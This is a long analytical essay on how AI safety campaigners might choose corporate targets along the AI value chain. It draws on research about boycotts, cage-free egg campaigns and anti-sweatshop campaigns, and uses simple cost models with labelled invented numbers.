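# Which companies AI safety campaigns should target: frontier labs, application companies, cloud providers or chip suppliers

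## The AI value chain and the four ways of choosing a target

A corporate campaign is organised pressure on a named company to adopt a specific change. Suppose an animal-welfare group tells a supermarket chain to stop selling eggs from caged hens by 2030, and pickets its shops until it agrees. The supermarket is the target, because the group names it and it could end the campaign by agreeing. The ask is the change in its egg-buying. The farms that keep the hens are not the target, although the group's purpose is to change what happens on them. Campaigners who want to stop a harm can therefore choose to target a company other than the one doing it.

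People who fear that advanced AI could escape human control or help someone build a weapon can press the labs that train the strongest models, the companies that sell products built on those models, the cloud providers that host them or the makers of the chips. Campaigns against caged hens, deforestation and sweatshops have tried several ways of choosing a target, and there is a record of how each went. To apply that record to AI, we first need to know who sells what to whom.

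### From the chip to the customer

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses some 13,000 public documents to map the industry. It defines a company as upstream of another when it supplies something the other needs for its AI work, and the buyer as downstream. Goods and services flow down this AI value chain in return for payment.

Chip designers, such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, are furthest up the value chain. They design accelerators, the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Nvidia supplies about 86% of all AI accelerators, according to Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*.

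The designers outsource manufacturing, mainly to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working accelerator. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory. To print its finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet scanners, which only the Dutch firm ASML sells.

Cloud providers buy the finished accelerators, install them in data centres and rent out the computing power. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud together earn 63% of the world's cloud revenue. Oracle and younger companies such as Crusoe compete for the rest.

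The cloud providers' most prominent customers are the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI (Grok), followed by DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France. Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 for computing capacity, whether or not it uses it, according to the company's prospectus as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

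Labs often reach their users through distributors. Apple and Google run the app stores that put chatbots on phones. Hugging Face runs the site from which developers download openly published models. The big cloud providers run marketplaces where a business can buy a lab's model through its existing cloud account, and the cloud provider keeps a fee. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic earned 11% of its revenue through cloud marketplaces in 2023, and that the share had grown to about 44% for January to September 2026.

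Application companies, such as Perplexity in search and Salesforce in business software, sell products built mainly on models that others trained. They pay the labs directly or through a cloud provider. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that an application tuned to the quirks of one model can be costly to move to another. Business and government customers, including banks, Uber and US government agencies, are at the end of the chain.

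Akimitsu measures how concentrated each layer is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every firm's market share, multiplied by 10,000. One firm with the whole market scores 10,000. A firm with 90% contributes 0.9 × 0.9 × 10,000, or 8,100, which is the score for advanced packaging. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated: about 1.2 for packaging, about 7 for the cloud (1,410) and nearly 9 for the use of frontier models (1,150). US competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, so by this measure the labs and clouds are fairly competitive and the bottlenecks are among the chip suppliers.

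The score for the labs is questionable, though, because Akimitsu took it from OpenRouter, a service that software developers use to send requests to many different models. Chinese models drew about 66% of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026. The score leaves out people who use ChatGPT on their phones, so it doesn't show campaigners which labs the public has heard of. The cloud figure is also only a proxy for AI, because it counts revenue from all kinds of computing.

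### Companies on several layers, and companies that own each other

Drawing the AI value chain as a line is misleading because some companies operate at several stages. Google designs its own AI chips, rents out computing power, trains Gemini, runs an app store and puts its models into the search engine that much of the world uses. Amazon and Microsoft sell their own models alongside those of the labs they host. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, a year after xAI bought the social network X, where its Grok models power a chatbot and an image generator. Cen and colleagues count 1,345 reported ties to other organisations for Google, the most of any company, followed by 1,163 for Nvidia and 1,031 for Microsoft. They count ties mentioned on English-language web pages, starting from 36 model developers, so their ranking reflects prominence more than money.

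Cloud and chip companies also own large pieces of the labs:

| Lab | Owners from other layers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon 14.6% and Google 13.4% at the stock-market listing of November 2026; Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC also bought shares |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, with more than $13 billion invested; Amazon ($50 billion) and Nvidia ($30 billion) joined the round of February 2026 |
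| Mistral | ASML, with about 11% and a seat on an advisory committee |

The OpenAI amounts for 2026 come from OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), the Anthropic stakes from Lichtenberg and the rest from Cen and colleagues. In many of these deals, the shareholder also rents computing power to the company it invests in. Baker's *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (2026) describes how Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, put money into Anthropic, which spends a good part of it on computing power from Amazon and Google.

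*Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, found that 55.2% of the money invested in AI firms from 2021 to 2025 came in deals with other AI firms. Of the value of deals between AI firms, 46.4% came from deals in which the investor and the recipient also traded with each other. The investor was usually the supplier. Both shares are probably too high, because the economists could see only the total size of each funding round and counted all of it if one investor qualified.

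Campaigns mostly can't reach a lab through its owners' votes. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, notes that no big technology company has a controlling stake in any of the labs, and that the partners' shares in Anthropic carry no ordinary vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, a single special share gives its seven founders 50.1% of the general vote. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the directors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule that trust.

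Amazon's and Google's leverage over Anthropic comes from their chip contracts and marketplace listings. Their ownership stakes make it harder for campaigners to get them to use that leverage. Lichtenberg estimates the two companies' combined paper gain on Anthropic at roughly $260 billion, which gives them a strong reason not to cut it off.

### Four rules for choosing

Campaigners can *press the leader*, hoping that the rest of the market will copy the most prominent company. But "leader" can mean two different companies, which campaigners easily confuse. The market leader has the largest share or the best-known name, while the practice leader already does the most on the issue, whatever its size. A concession from the market leader covers many customers at once. One from the practice leader is easier to win, but mainly shows that the change is possible.

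A campaign can target a *laggard*, a company whose practices are behind those of its competitors. The company cannot easily claim that a change is impossible when its rivals have already made it, and the comparison embarrasses it. A market leader may also be a laggard, which is another reason to consider a company's size and conduct separately.

*Press the chokepoint.* A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain where few companies handle most of the flow and could refuse to serve others. If such a company makes good conduct a condition of supply, it reaches all its customers at once, including those that campaigners could not embarrass. Akimitsu shows that a rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product only in proportion to the input's share of that cost, so a supplier of something cheap but irreplaceable can influence its customers far more by refusing to sell than by raising its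 prices.

One way to choose a target is to press a downstream firm with an exposed brand, meaning a company near the final customer whose sales depend on its name and which buys from the firms that cause the harm. Nike owned none of the factories where children sewed its shoes in the early 1990s and at first disowned the conditions there, but public pressure made it accept responsibility for its suppliers. *Thinking Upstream* (Widder and Wong, 2023) uses this case to argue for similar scrutiny of AI. Boycotts rely on the same exposure, though most fail. Of the 210 boycotts in research described in Kellogg Insight's *How do activists create change*, about 22% ended with the company giving way.

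Some activists reject ranking labs by conduct. Felix de Simone is an organiser at PauseAI US, which wants a halt to the development of human-level AI. He told the news site Transformer, for its article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that some people in AI safety still sort the labs into good guys and bad guys when all of them are in the same dangerous race. Whether that complaint is fair depends on the campaign's goal. Small differences in testing policies hardly matter to a campaign that wants every lab to stop, but they are the best material for one that wants better testing.

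### The ladder of asks

Groups that press AI companies want very different things, and the things differ most in what they would cost the company.

The easiest step for a lab is to publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Writing one takes staff time, and a careful lawyer can draft it so that it commits the company to very little.

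Allowing outside testing is riskier for a lab. Independent evaluators get access to a model before its release, or work inside the lab as "embedded" evaluators, which could lead to delays, leaks and unwelcome findings. At least one lab still seems willing to accept these risks, as Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will take embedded evaluators.

The next demand is that a company refuse certain customers or uses, such as weapons or mass surveillance. The company loses revenue, but it can usually say how much. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) includes the example of Google, where employee protests halted the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. The same refusal would cost far more for a firm that depends on defence contracts, so this demand's place in the ranking varies by company.

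The demand to stop training stronger models is at the top. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as saying that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI. A lab that believes this will see the demand as a request to shut down. Campaigners could soften it by asking each lab to promise to stop if the others do too. The first lab to sign would give up much less, but for the same reason the promise may achieve nothing until the last lab signs.

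The best target changes from rung to rung, because companies on different layers can grant different things:

| Ask | Who can grant it | Who could make it a condition of doing business |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The lab | Clouds, app stores, application-layer companies, business customers |
| Allow outside testing | The lab | The same companies |
| Refuse certain customers or uses | Any company, for its own sales | Its suppliers, through their contract terms |
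| Stop training stronger models | The lab | Chip suppliers and clouds, by withholding computing power |

The right-hand column describes what companies could do, though few have much reason to do it unprompted. Widder and Wong put some hope in "choosy" customers who routinely ask suppliers how they made a system, and more in governments, because lawmakers can require them to be choosy. An application company can ask its lab for test results right away, at almost no expense. But it cannot stop the lab from training the next model, because the lab would lose only one customer among thousands if the company left. A campaign to stop that training would therefore gain almost nothing by targeting a brand-exposed application company. A chip supplier would be a decisive target if anyone could persuade it.

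Pi and colleagues studied 43 cases in which people contested an AI system, and found that outcomes depended partly on how tangible the harm was and whether the organisation had a workable alternative. They chose the cases for variety, so they cannot say how often such efforts succeed. Still, the second condition fits the ladder well, because a lab can easily find another way to test a model but cannot remain a frontier lab without training the next one.

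### Companies and governments

Lobbying a government differs from campaigning to change one company, even when the same people do both. Lobbyists seek a rule that binds every company at once, so that none has to fear losing ground to rivals that did not sign. An agreement with one company can come much sooner, but the company can later withdraw from it. Government rules can also be reversed or weakened. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to soften and delay its AI Act, as Transformer reported. For years, people in AI safety worked mainly in government posts and the labs' own research teams. That has begun to change. In 2025, hunger strikers, one of them outside Google DeepMind's London offices, addressed their demands to the labs.

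The two activities also overlap, because companies lobby too. In August 2025, a network of political funding groups called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry. Its backers included Perplexity and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. A campaign can also ask a company to stop funding such groups.

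## Why a company gives in

Tyler Johnston worked on corporate campaigns at The Humane League, an animal-welfare group that presses food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and then left to explore whether the same approach could work on AI. He came to believe that most companies decide by a simple sum. They give in when they expect that withstanding the campaign will cost at least as much as agreeing. If C is the campaign cost, meaning what the company expects to lose by resisting, and A is the ask cost, meaning what it expects to lose by agreeing, then:

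*the company gives in if C ≥ A*

Managers have to guess both C and A. C includes bad press, unhappy staff, nervous business partners and the chance of new regulation, and managers have to estimate how all of these would affect future revenue. A is easier to work out, at least for eggs, but it also includes indirect effects. Cage-free eggs are good marketing, which lowers A, but other activists may see a company that gives in as an easy target, which raises it. Johnston admitted that the rule was an oversimplification, since managers sometimes do the right thing, and that he based it on experience rather than statistics. He still thought that something like it explained most of the difference between companies that gave in and companies that didn't.

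Campaigners have their own sum to do, because they can't afford to press everyone:

*V = P × (D + S) − R*

The value of a target to the campaigners (V) depends on the chance that it concedes (P), the direct effect of the concession (D), the resulting change in companies they did not target (S) and what the campaign spends (R). C and A affect V only through P, so a company that is almost certain to give in can still be a poor target if its concession changes little and no other company copies it.

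### Three asks with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. A restaurant chain spends $10 million a year on eggs, and cage-free eggs cost 20% more, so agreeing would cost it $2 million a year. The campaigners can't see how much the chain's managers expect to lose by resisting. They guess between $1 million and $6 million a year, with every figure in that range equally likely. The chain gives in if the true figure is at least $2 million. Four-fifths of the range is above $2 million, so P, the probability that the chain gives in, is 80%.

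Suppose campaigners ask a frontier lab to publish a safety framework, which would cost the lab $3 million in staff time and legal advice. They guess that its managers expect to lose between nothing and $10 million by refusing, with every amount in that range equally likely. The lab gives in if its managers expect to lose more than $3 million, so the chance that it gives in is 70%. Now suppose the same campaign asks the lab to hold back a finished model for three months. The lab expects the model to earn $100 million a month, so agreeing would cost it at least $300 million. That is 30 times the most that the campaign could cost it, so the chance that it gives in is zero.

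To compare the three, the campaigners put a price on each result, namely the most they would pay for it if it were for sale. In millions of dollars:

| | Chain changes its eggs | Lab publishes a framework | Lab delays a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask cost (A) | 2 | 3 | 300 or more |
| Campaign cost (C) | 1 to 6 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| Chance of concession (P) | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| Direct effect (D) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 20 |
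| Spillover (S) | 0.5 | 0.6 | −5 |
| Resources spent (R) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of the target (V) | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.5 |

The spillover from the delay is negative because rivals would pick up the lab's customers and have a reason to hurry.

The delay campaign's poor result depends heavily on the guess about C. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the managers fear losing more than $300 million, perhaps because they think their best researchers will quit. Then V is 0.05 × 15 − 0.5, or $0.25 million, and the delay campaign becomes slightly better than the framework campaign. At 1%, it loses money again. Nobody can tell a 5% chance from a 1% chance before the campaign starts, so people who agree on every other number can reasonably disagree about whether to ask for a delay.

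### Whether a race makes labs immovable

Johnston worried that A might have no upper limit for AI. A food company can start buying cage-free eggs within months and knows roughly what it will pay. Its ask cost is low and, more importantly, its managers can work out the most they could lose before they sign. The managers of the lab in the example cannot do this, because the lab might lose three months of sales or lose its place in the market for good. If they put the chance of losing that place at one in a thousand and value it at $500 billion, that possibility alone adds $500 million to A.

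Johnston gave the example of Google, which had more than 90% of web search but, by his account, went into "code-red" mode when Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing. A company can't lose more than it is worth, but that limit is little help to campaigners, since Lichtenberg's figures for Amazon's and Google's stakes imply that Anthropic is worth more than $900 billion. Johnston reasoned that if the labs are right about how much money there is in AI, a campaign would have to threaten a ridiculously large loss to win safeguards that matter. He suspected that the oil industry has withstood so much bad press for the same reason.

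Jamie Harris, who had studied earlier social movements for lessons that AI safety campaigners could use, replied that the race also raises C, the cost a campaign can impose. If falling a few months behind is so expensive, anything that could slow a lab by a few months is a powerful threat. Johnston agreed, and said he had become much less sure that campaigns could not impose high enough costs, because bad publicity and other setbacks also cost a company more in a competitive market.

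A little algebra shows how far Harris's reply applies. Let *m* be what the lab loses for each month it falls behind its rivals. The lab loses *km* by agreeing to an ask that would put it *k* months behind, and *dm* by resisting a campaign that would put it *d* months behind through resignations or managers' lost time. It gives in if *dm* ≥ *km*. Because *m* cancels out, the decision depends only on the lengths of the two delays, however fierce the race.

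Some of the costs that campaigners can impose, such as cancelled subscriptions, don't come from slowing the lab down. If these costs total *b*, the lab now gives in if *b* ≥ (*k* − *d*)*m*. If the ask would slow the lab more than the campaign would, *k* − *d* is positive and a fiercer race makes a concession less likely. If the campaign would slow it more, the lab should give in no matter how fierce the race is. So Harris is right about small asks, such as publishing a framework, but Johnston's original worry still applies to an open-ended halt to training, where *k* has no limit.

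Campaigners can also lower *k* by making the same demand of the lab's rivals. Experience in other industries gives this some support. *What drives firm response to stakeholders?* (2014), from the Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship, found that companies are more likely to respond well when a group makes its request to several of them. But that finding covers requests of all kinds, most of which cost far less than delaying a product.

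Harris also suggested matching the type of cost to the company. In the anti-abortion movement, boycotting everything one company sold looked more promising than boycotting one type of product from every company. By that logic, Microsoft might have more to lose from a badly behaved chatbot than OpenAI would, because angry customers could also drop Microsoft's other products.

### The campaign as a bargain

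The economists Baron and Diermeier had already added a reward, such as public praise, to Johnston's rule in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (2007), which presents a mathematical theory without data. An activist makes a demand, promises a reward *r* if the company meets it and threatens harm *h* if the company refuses. The company accepts if *r* + *h* is at least as large as the profit it would lose by complying.

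The activist doesn't know whether the company will weigh the offer at all. With probability *p* it will, and otherwise it refuses whatever the activist does. In the simplest version of the theory, each unit of change costs the company η and is worth γ to the activist. Harm costs the activist β times its square, because each extra bit of damage is harder to do than the last. The best threat for the activist to make is then:

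*h* = (γ / 2ηβ) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The last part of the formula is the odds that the company is responsive. At *p* = 50% the odds are 1, and at *p* = 90% they are 9, so the activist should threaten the company with the higher *p* with nine times as much harm. The activist can make a bigger threat against a company that will probably give in because the activist spends resources on the harm only if the company refuses.

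The best demand also rises with the company's current conduct, because the activist asks for a step up from it. A lab that publishes more than its rivals should therefore expect campaigners to ask it to publish even more. The size of the step depends on η. If each unit of change becomes twice as expensive for the company, the best step shrinks to a quarter. A race makes change more expensive for labs, so campaigners have a reason to ask for less, unless Harris is right that the race also makes damage easier to inflict.

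Companies can try to head off a campaign by improving before anyone asks. But Baron and Diermeier point out that the activist can treat the improvement as the new starting point and demand more. Improving early helps a company only if activists can credibly promise to leave it alone or will move on to another target. When several companies are possible targets, each has a reason to be slightly better than the next. Baron and Diermeier compare this to an auction in which the prize is escaping the campaign. The whole industry can end up changing more than it would if the activist had only one company to press, which is one way spillover could happen.

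A company may refuse a demand it could easily afford because it wants activists to think it is tough, so campaigners may be wrong to take a refusal as proof that the demand was too expensive. The company's worry about looking soft is sometimes reasonable. Charles Eesley and two co-authors found that giving in made a company more likely to face further action only where activists used protests and boycotts, according to strategy+business' *Sorting through Corporate Protest Tactics*. Companies that had given in to shareholders' proposals faced fewer contentious ones later.

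### Whom activists choose

The traits that attract a campaign are mostly different from those that make a company surrender to it.

Lenox and Eesley (2009), in *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets*, tested their simple model on 552 U.S. environmental campaigns against 273 firms from 1988 to 2003. Activists were less likely to target smaller and less visible firms, according to Breitinger and Bonardi's (2016) summary in *Private Politics Daily*. Lenox and Eesley also argue that activists should prefer companies with little cash, because a rich company can pay for lawyers and public-relations staff and is harder to hurt.

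Other researchers have found that activists prefer financially successful companies, which seems to contradict this. Both findings may be true, because a company can have large sales and little spare cash. When a study says activists target "large, wealthy firms", it is worth checking whether the author means sales, profits or money in the bank.

Breitinger and Bonardi studied routine criticism, rather than campaigns, directed at 451 of the world's largest companies in the media and on the internet between 2006 and 2009. They asked whether critics look for the worst problems or go where they will get attention, and found that critics mostly seek attention. Critics concentrated on big, visible companies, on those that sell food or clothing to the public, and on controversial industries such as tobacco and mining. They also preferred companies based in countries with high living standards and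 good education, where more people would listen.

A company's conduct also affects whether activists target it, though researchers disagree about how. One study of 1,944 shareholder resolutions at 600 US firms in the 1990s, also summarised by Breitinger and Bonardi, found that companies with worse social records received more of them. In Baron's *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism* (2016), by contrast, activists expect to gain most from "soft" companies, the ones most vulnerable to pressure. McDonnell, Soule and King combine the two ideas in *Taking Aim* (2017). They argue that activists target the companies that have been most receptive or most resistant in the past and leave those in between alone, and they tracked 300 large firms over 15 years to test this.

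A stubborn opponent can help a movement recruit supporters and raise money, which the formula for V leaves out. This can be a reason to target even the most resistant company, where P is close to zero. Campaigners who choose a target for this reason should count it as a separate benefit, because otherwise they may convince themselves that the company is about to give in.

### Who gives in

The best-known evidence comes from Brayden King of Northwestern University, who collected boycotts that five national US newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. King (2011) writes in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* that the main result of his 2008 study was that companies were most likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention, and that the attention had more effect if the company's reputation had recently fallen. Earlier falls in sales made no statistically significant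 difference, according to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*.

King's 2011 study also deals with reputation but seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) gives the main figures from the study, which covered 133 boycotts of 177 companies. A target's share price fell by half a percent on average after the announcement, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage if the boycott continued. The companies that *Fortune* magazine ranked as most admired escaped the initial fall, but they attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as unranked companies. King concluded that admired companies were better off conceding early.

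King's 2008 study, however, found that companies with strong reputations tended to stand firm. The two results are compatible because he measured concessions in 2008 and damage in 2011. The 2008 data suggest that admired companies often don't follow his advice. A famous and well-liked target will therefore bring campaigners publicity, but one whose reputation has recently suffered is more likely to give them what they want.

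The 2011 results also suggest that campaigns can put resources into the wrong things. Well-organised sponsors, public demonstrations and celebrity supporters all brought more news coverage, but none of them directly affected the share price. The target's own traits mattered more. Large companies were vulnerable to both damaging coverage and a fall in share price, while companies with spare resources were better protected from a fall in share price, which fits Lenox and Eesley's argument about cash.

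The size of C is unclear. A half-percent fall in the share price of a company worth $100 billion would erase $500 million of its value, far more than any restaurant chain would spend on better eggs. But a share price can recover, and Baron (2003) judged the evidence from earlier share-price studies to be largely inconclusive. Lost sales put even less pressure on a company. "The typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue", King says in *Do Boycotts Work?* from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research. Some of the damage may be political. A study described in Corporations and Health Watch's *Blacklisted Businesses* found that politicians returned a larger share of companies' campaign contributions after a boycott. Labs that want support in Congress might care more about that than about lost subscriptions.

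Companies can also limit the damage they suffer from resisting a campaign. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) studied 221 boycotts and found that the targets publicised more of their good works, such as charity and environmental projects, especially when the boycott got more coverage. This lets a company repair its image without admitting that the activists have a point.

Suppose the restaurant chain's managers expect to lose $5 million by resisting and $2 million by agreeing, so they are about to give in. Their advertising agency then offers a $500,000 campaign about the chain's gifts to children's hospitals, which would cut the expected damage to $1 million. Resisting would now cost $1.5 million in total, so the managers refuse and the hens stay in their cages. C in Johnston's rule should therefore be the cost of the cheapest way to resist, and campaigners who ignore this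 will overestimate their chances. An AI lab could do much the same by announcing a grant for safety research when campaigners have asked it to let in outside testers.

A campaign that wins no immediate concessions may still make the next one easier. McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, followed 300 large US companies from 1993 to 2009. Companies that activists challenged more often were more likely to set up a board committee on social responsibility or publish regular reports on it. They did so to defend themselves, but afterwards they became more receptive to shareholders' proposals on social issues. The committees made it someone's job inside the company to follow these issues, and outsiders could check the reports.

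None of these studies of boycotts measures the ask cost, although it is half of Johnston's rule. The most direct test of its effect is a 2022 draft paper on US electric utilities by Rao, Fremeth and Holburn, *Negotiating Agreements with Environmental Activists in the Shadow of Regulation*. It covers hearings from 1990 to 2015 in which state regulators set electricity prices. Environmental groups can take part in these hearings and negotiate a settlement with the utility. Utilities that relied more on coal, and so had more to lose by agreeing, were less likely to settle. So were those that sold more of their power to businesses, which object to higher prices.

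Both effects were weaker where more of the regulators were Democrats, who are likely to be closer to the environmentalists' views. A costly demand was less of an obstacle when the company feared that the regulator would side with the activists. Utilities rarely have a brand to protect, so this is encouraging for campaigns against companies that the public hardly knows. It also suggests that some demands are too expensive to win unless the company fears government action.

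In *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action*, Eesley and Lenox (2006) drew on more than 600 actions by outside groups and argued that a group's power depends on the combination of who is asking, what they want and which company they ask. According to the Boston College brief, companies respond better to groups with more money and to requests that the public considers legitimate. Most AI safety groups have been small and new, with an unfamiliar worry, so they start at a disadvantage in both money and perceived legitimacy.

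### Why success rates mislead

Past campaigns don't give a single value for P because the published rates differ. In King's 2008 sample, 53 of 144 companies (37%) conceded. In his 2011 sample, which came from the same newspapers and years, about 25% did. Among the 210 boycotts in Kellogg Insight's account, the rate was about 22%.

A bigger problem is that none of these samples is random. Suppose campaigners write to 100 companies and 40 agree in private. The campaigners launch boycotts against the other 60, and 15 of those give in. Newspapers cover only 20 of the boycotts, including 10 of the successful ones. A researcher working from newspapers will report a success rate of 50%, while one with a full list of boycotts will report 25%. The campaigners know that 55 of the 100 companies met their demands.

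The invented figures exaggerate, but both distortions also occur in real data. Baron (2003) notes that people generally remember the boycotts that worked, and thinks a complete list would probably show that most fail. Published success rates are therefore too high. But they also leave out threats that work without being carried out. Breitinger and Bonardi observe that both sides would usually save money by settling early, so in theory a full campaign shouldn't happen at all. The campaigns that do happen probably involve an unusual number of companies that are stubborn or that misjudged their opponents, and counting only those makes campaigners look weaker than they are.

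Rao and colleagues tried to correct for selection by estimating what leads activists to join a hearing and adjusting their results for that choice. Most success rates that campaigners quote have no such correction, and they come largely from companies that activists picked because they looked vulnerable. A 25% success rate among well-known companies that people can boycott is therefore a poor guide to the chance that Nvidia would give in, because campaigners would choose Nvidia for its control over the chip supply, whether or not it was vulnerable.

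## Brand-exposed downstream firms: what the sweatshop campaigns show

Clothing and shoe brands were far easier to hurt than a chip maker would be. But most didn't own the factories that the anti-sweatshop campaigners of the 1990s wanted to change. Bad publicity for Nike helped a woman gluing soles in Indonesia only if Nike then got the factory's owner to treat her better and somebody paid for it.

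### How pressure on a brand reaches a factory

Campaigners start by linking a name that shoppers know to an unfamiliar factory. In 1996 the National Labor Committee, an American campaign group, brought Wendy Diaz, a 15-year-old Honduran garment worker, to the United States to confront Kathie Lee Gifford, a television presenter whose clothing line Wal-Mart sold. Around the same time, a garment workers' union found a New York sweatshop sewing clothes for the same line.

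The brand's managers then weigh the damage against the cost of agreeing. If they give in, they usually write a code of conduct for suppliers or add the new conditions to their contracts, and warn that they will move their orders if a factory doesn't comply. Each factory owner must then decide whether to meet the conditions.

The economists Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse, who studied Indonesia's factories, describe the owner's choice with a formula for minimum-wage laws in Harrison and Scorse (2004), *Moving Up or Moving Out?*. Let *G* be what the owner gains by breaking the rule, *μ* the chance that someone finds out and *F* the penalty. An owner whom someone catches has to raise wages anyway, so breaking the rule only brings in *G* if nobody notices. The owner obeys if:

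*μF* ≥ (1 − *μ*)*G*

Suppose a factory owner saves $50,000 a year by underpaying 500 workers by $100 each (these figures are invented). Indonesia's legal fine for underpayment was about $50 in the mid-1990s, so the owner would obey the law only if detection were practically certain. Suppose also that a brand's orders bring the factory $200,000 a year in profit, and the brand will cancel them if it discovers the underpayment. The owner should then obey once the chance of discovery reaches 20%. But if other buyers would take most of the output, so that losing the brand costs only $30,000, the chance has to be above 62%.

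Traceable goods raise *μ*. If a company doesn't publish its list of suppliers, or if a factory quietly subcontracts to a smaller workshop, campaigners may never connect a garment to where it was sewn. Knowing the address isn't always enough either. In September 2012 a fire killed at least 262 workers at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Pakistan, a month after it earned a respected certificate from an inspection by a hired auditor.

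The brand's buying power determines how large *F* is. If a brand takes 3% of a factory's output, the owner can ignore its request for a new staircase. Even a big customer has little power if the owner can sell the same T-shirts to a discount chain that doesn't ask about working conditions. Brands can get around both problems by acting together, since an owner who refuses them all has few buyers left.

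The threat is also dangerous, because a brand that leaves does nothing for the workers. Phillips-Van Heusen, an American shirt company, faced demonstrations over a factory in Guatemala whose workers were trying to form a union. They succeeded at first, but the company closed the factory in 1999. When television reporters exposed child labour at Wal-Mart's suppliers in Bangladesh in 1993, the industry hurried to clean up its image and, according to one scholar, simply pushed the children aside.

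### Who pays

*Improving the Conditions of Workers?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2005) cites a 1998 interview with Nike in which overseas factory labour made up about 4% of the cost of a $90 shoe, or $3.60. Doubling the workers' pay would therefore add the same amount to each pair. A brand could absorb that or pass it on, and few shoppers would notice.

Doubling wages can ruin the factory. Suppose it sells each pair of shoes to the brand for $20 and keeps $1.50 as profit. If the brand demands double wages and still pays $20, the factory loses $2.10 on every pair. Its owner can refuse, fake the payroll, speed up the work or close. A brand that wants the higher wages to last has to pay more for its shoes.

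Brands have resisted paying factories more. Nova and Kline (2018), in *Social Labeling and Supply Chain Reform*, argue that pressure on prices is the main reason conditions in clothing factories don't improve, and that the industry can't admit this because it sets those prices. They defend a plan, backed by many American universities, to make companies that sell university-branded clothes pay factories a fair price. The industry fought the plan, and nobody had put it into practice when they wrote. Garment workers' real wages fell in most producing countries between 2001 and 2011, after the campaigns had made codes of conduct normal.

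### Which companies campaigners shamed

In the 1990s, campaigners could credibly have accused nearly any large clothing company of profiting from sweatshops, but they targeted only some. To find out why, the sociologists Tim Bartley and Curtis Child followed 151 large American clothing, textile and footwear companies from 1993 to 2000 and searched two trade journals for protests, leafleting and lawsuits against each. Campaigners had targeted 40 of them.

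Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are “Named and Shamed” by Activists* (2014) reports that size, a prominent brand and a good reputation each made a company more likely to be targeted, and that companies with all three were almost certain to be. Companies that advertised heavily had more than twice the odds of being targeted compared with other companies, as did those that executives and analysts rated above average for their industry. Heavy use of foreign factories made little difference by itself.

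Campaigners scrutinised the fashion company Liz Claiborne over its suppliers but left Tultex, a sportswear maker, alone. A Mexican factory that sewed Tultex's shirts was dark and cramped, much like a nearby one that made Liz Claiborne's jeans. Tultex had brands too, but it hadn't spent much on building their image, and the business world didn't think highly of it.

A weakness of choosing targets by their brands is that workers whose employer supplies an obscure company get no help. But the choice wasn't entirely unfair. Campaigners most often picked "branded marketers", which design and advertise clothes but own no factories. In Stanford Social Innovation Review, Bartley suspected that these companies were also the most ruthless at squeezing their suppliers, because they focused so much on marketing, but the data don't measure conditions in the factories.

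### What shaming cost the companies

In an earlier paper, Bartley and Child examined the damage that sweatshop campaigns did to companies. Sales fell only for specialised clothing and footwear brands, according to the summary in Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *How does “naming and shaming” by Social Movements influence corporations?* (2014). Share prices also fell after major events, at least for a while. Ratings of corporate responsibility changed, and companies with good reputations became slightly less well regarded, but the business world's own ranking of companies stayed much the same.

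Soule (2021), a Stanford scholar of protest against companies, reports that sales fell 4.7% after the anti-sweatshop campaigns and that share returns fell short by 1.5%. Soule gives a smaller shortfall in share returns, 1.03%, for protests by many different movements between 1962 and 1990. A general retailer that also sells toys and groceries would probably be little affected, which fits the finding about specialised brands.

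Few shoppers stop buying from a brand because of how its workers are treated. *Socially Conscious Consumer* describes an experiment in which Gap put labels about fair labour standards on clothes in its Banana Republic outlet stores. The labels raised sales substantially among women shopping for a more expensive item, but had no effect among people buying cheaper clothes. A brand whose customers pay extra for what its name stands for therefore has more to lose from a sweatshop campaign than a discount chain, even if both buy from the same factory.

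### What happened to the workers in Indonesia

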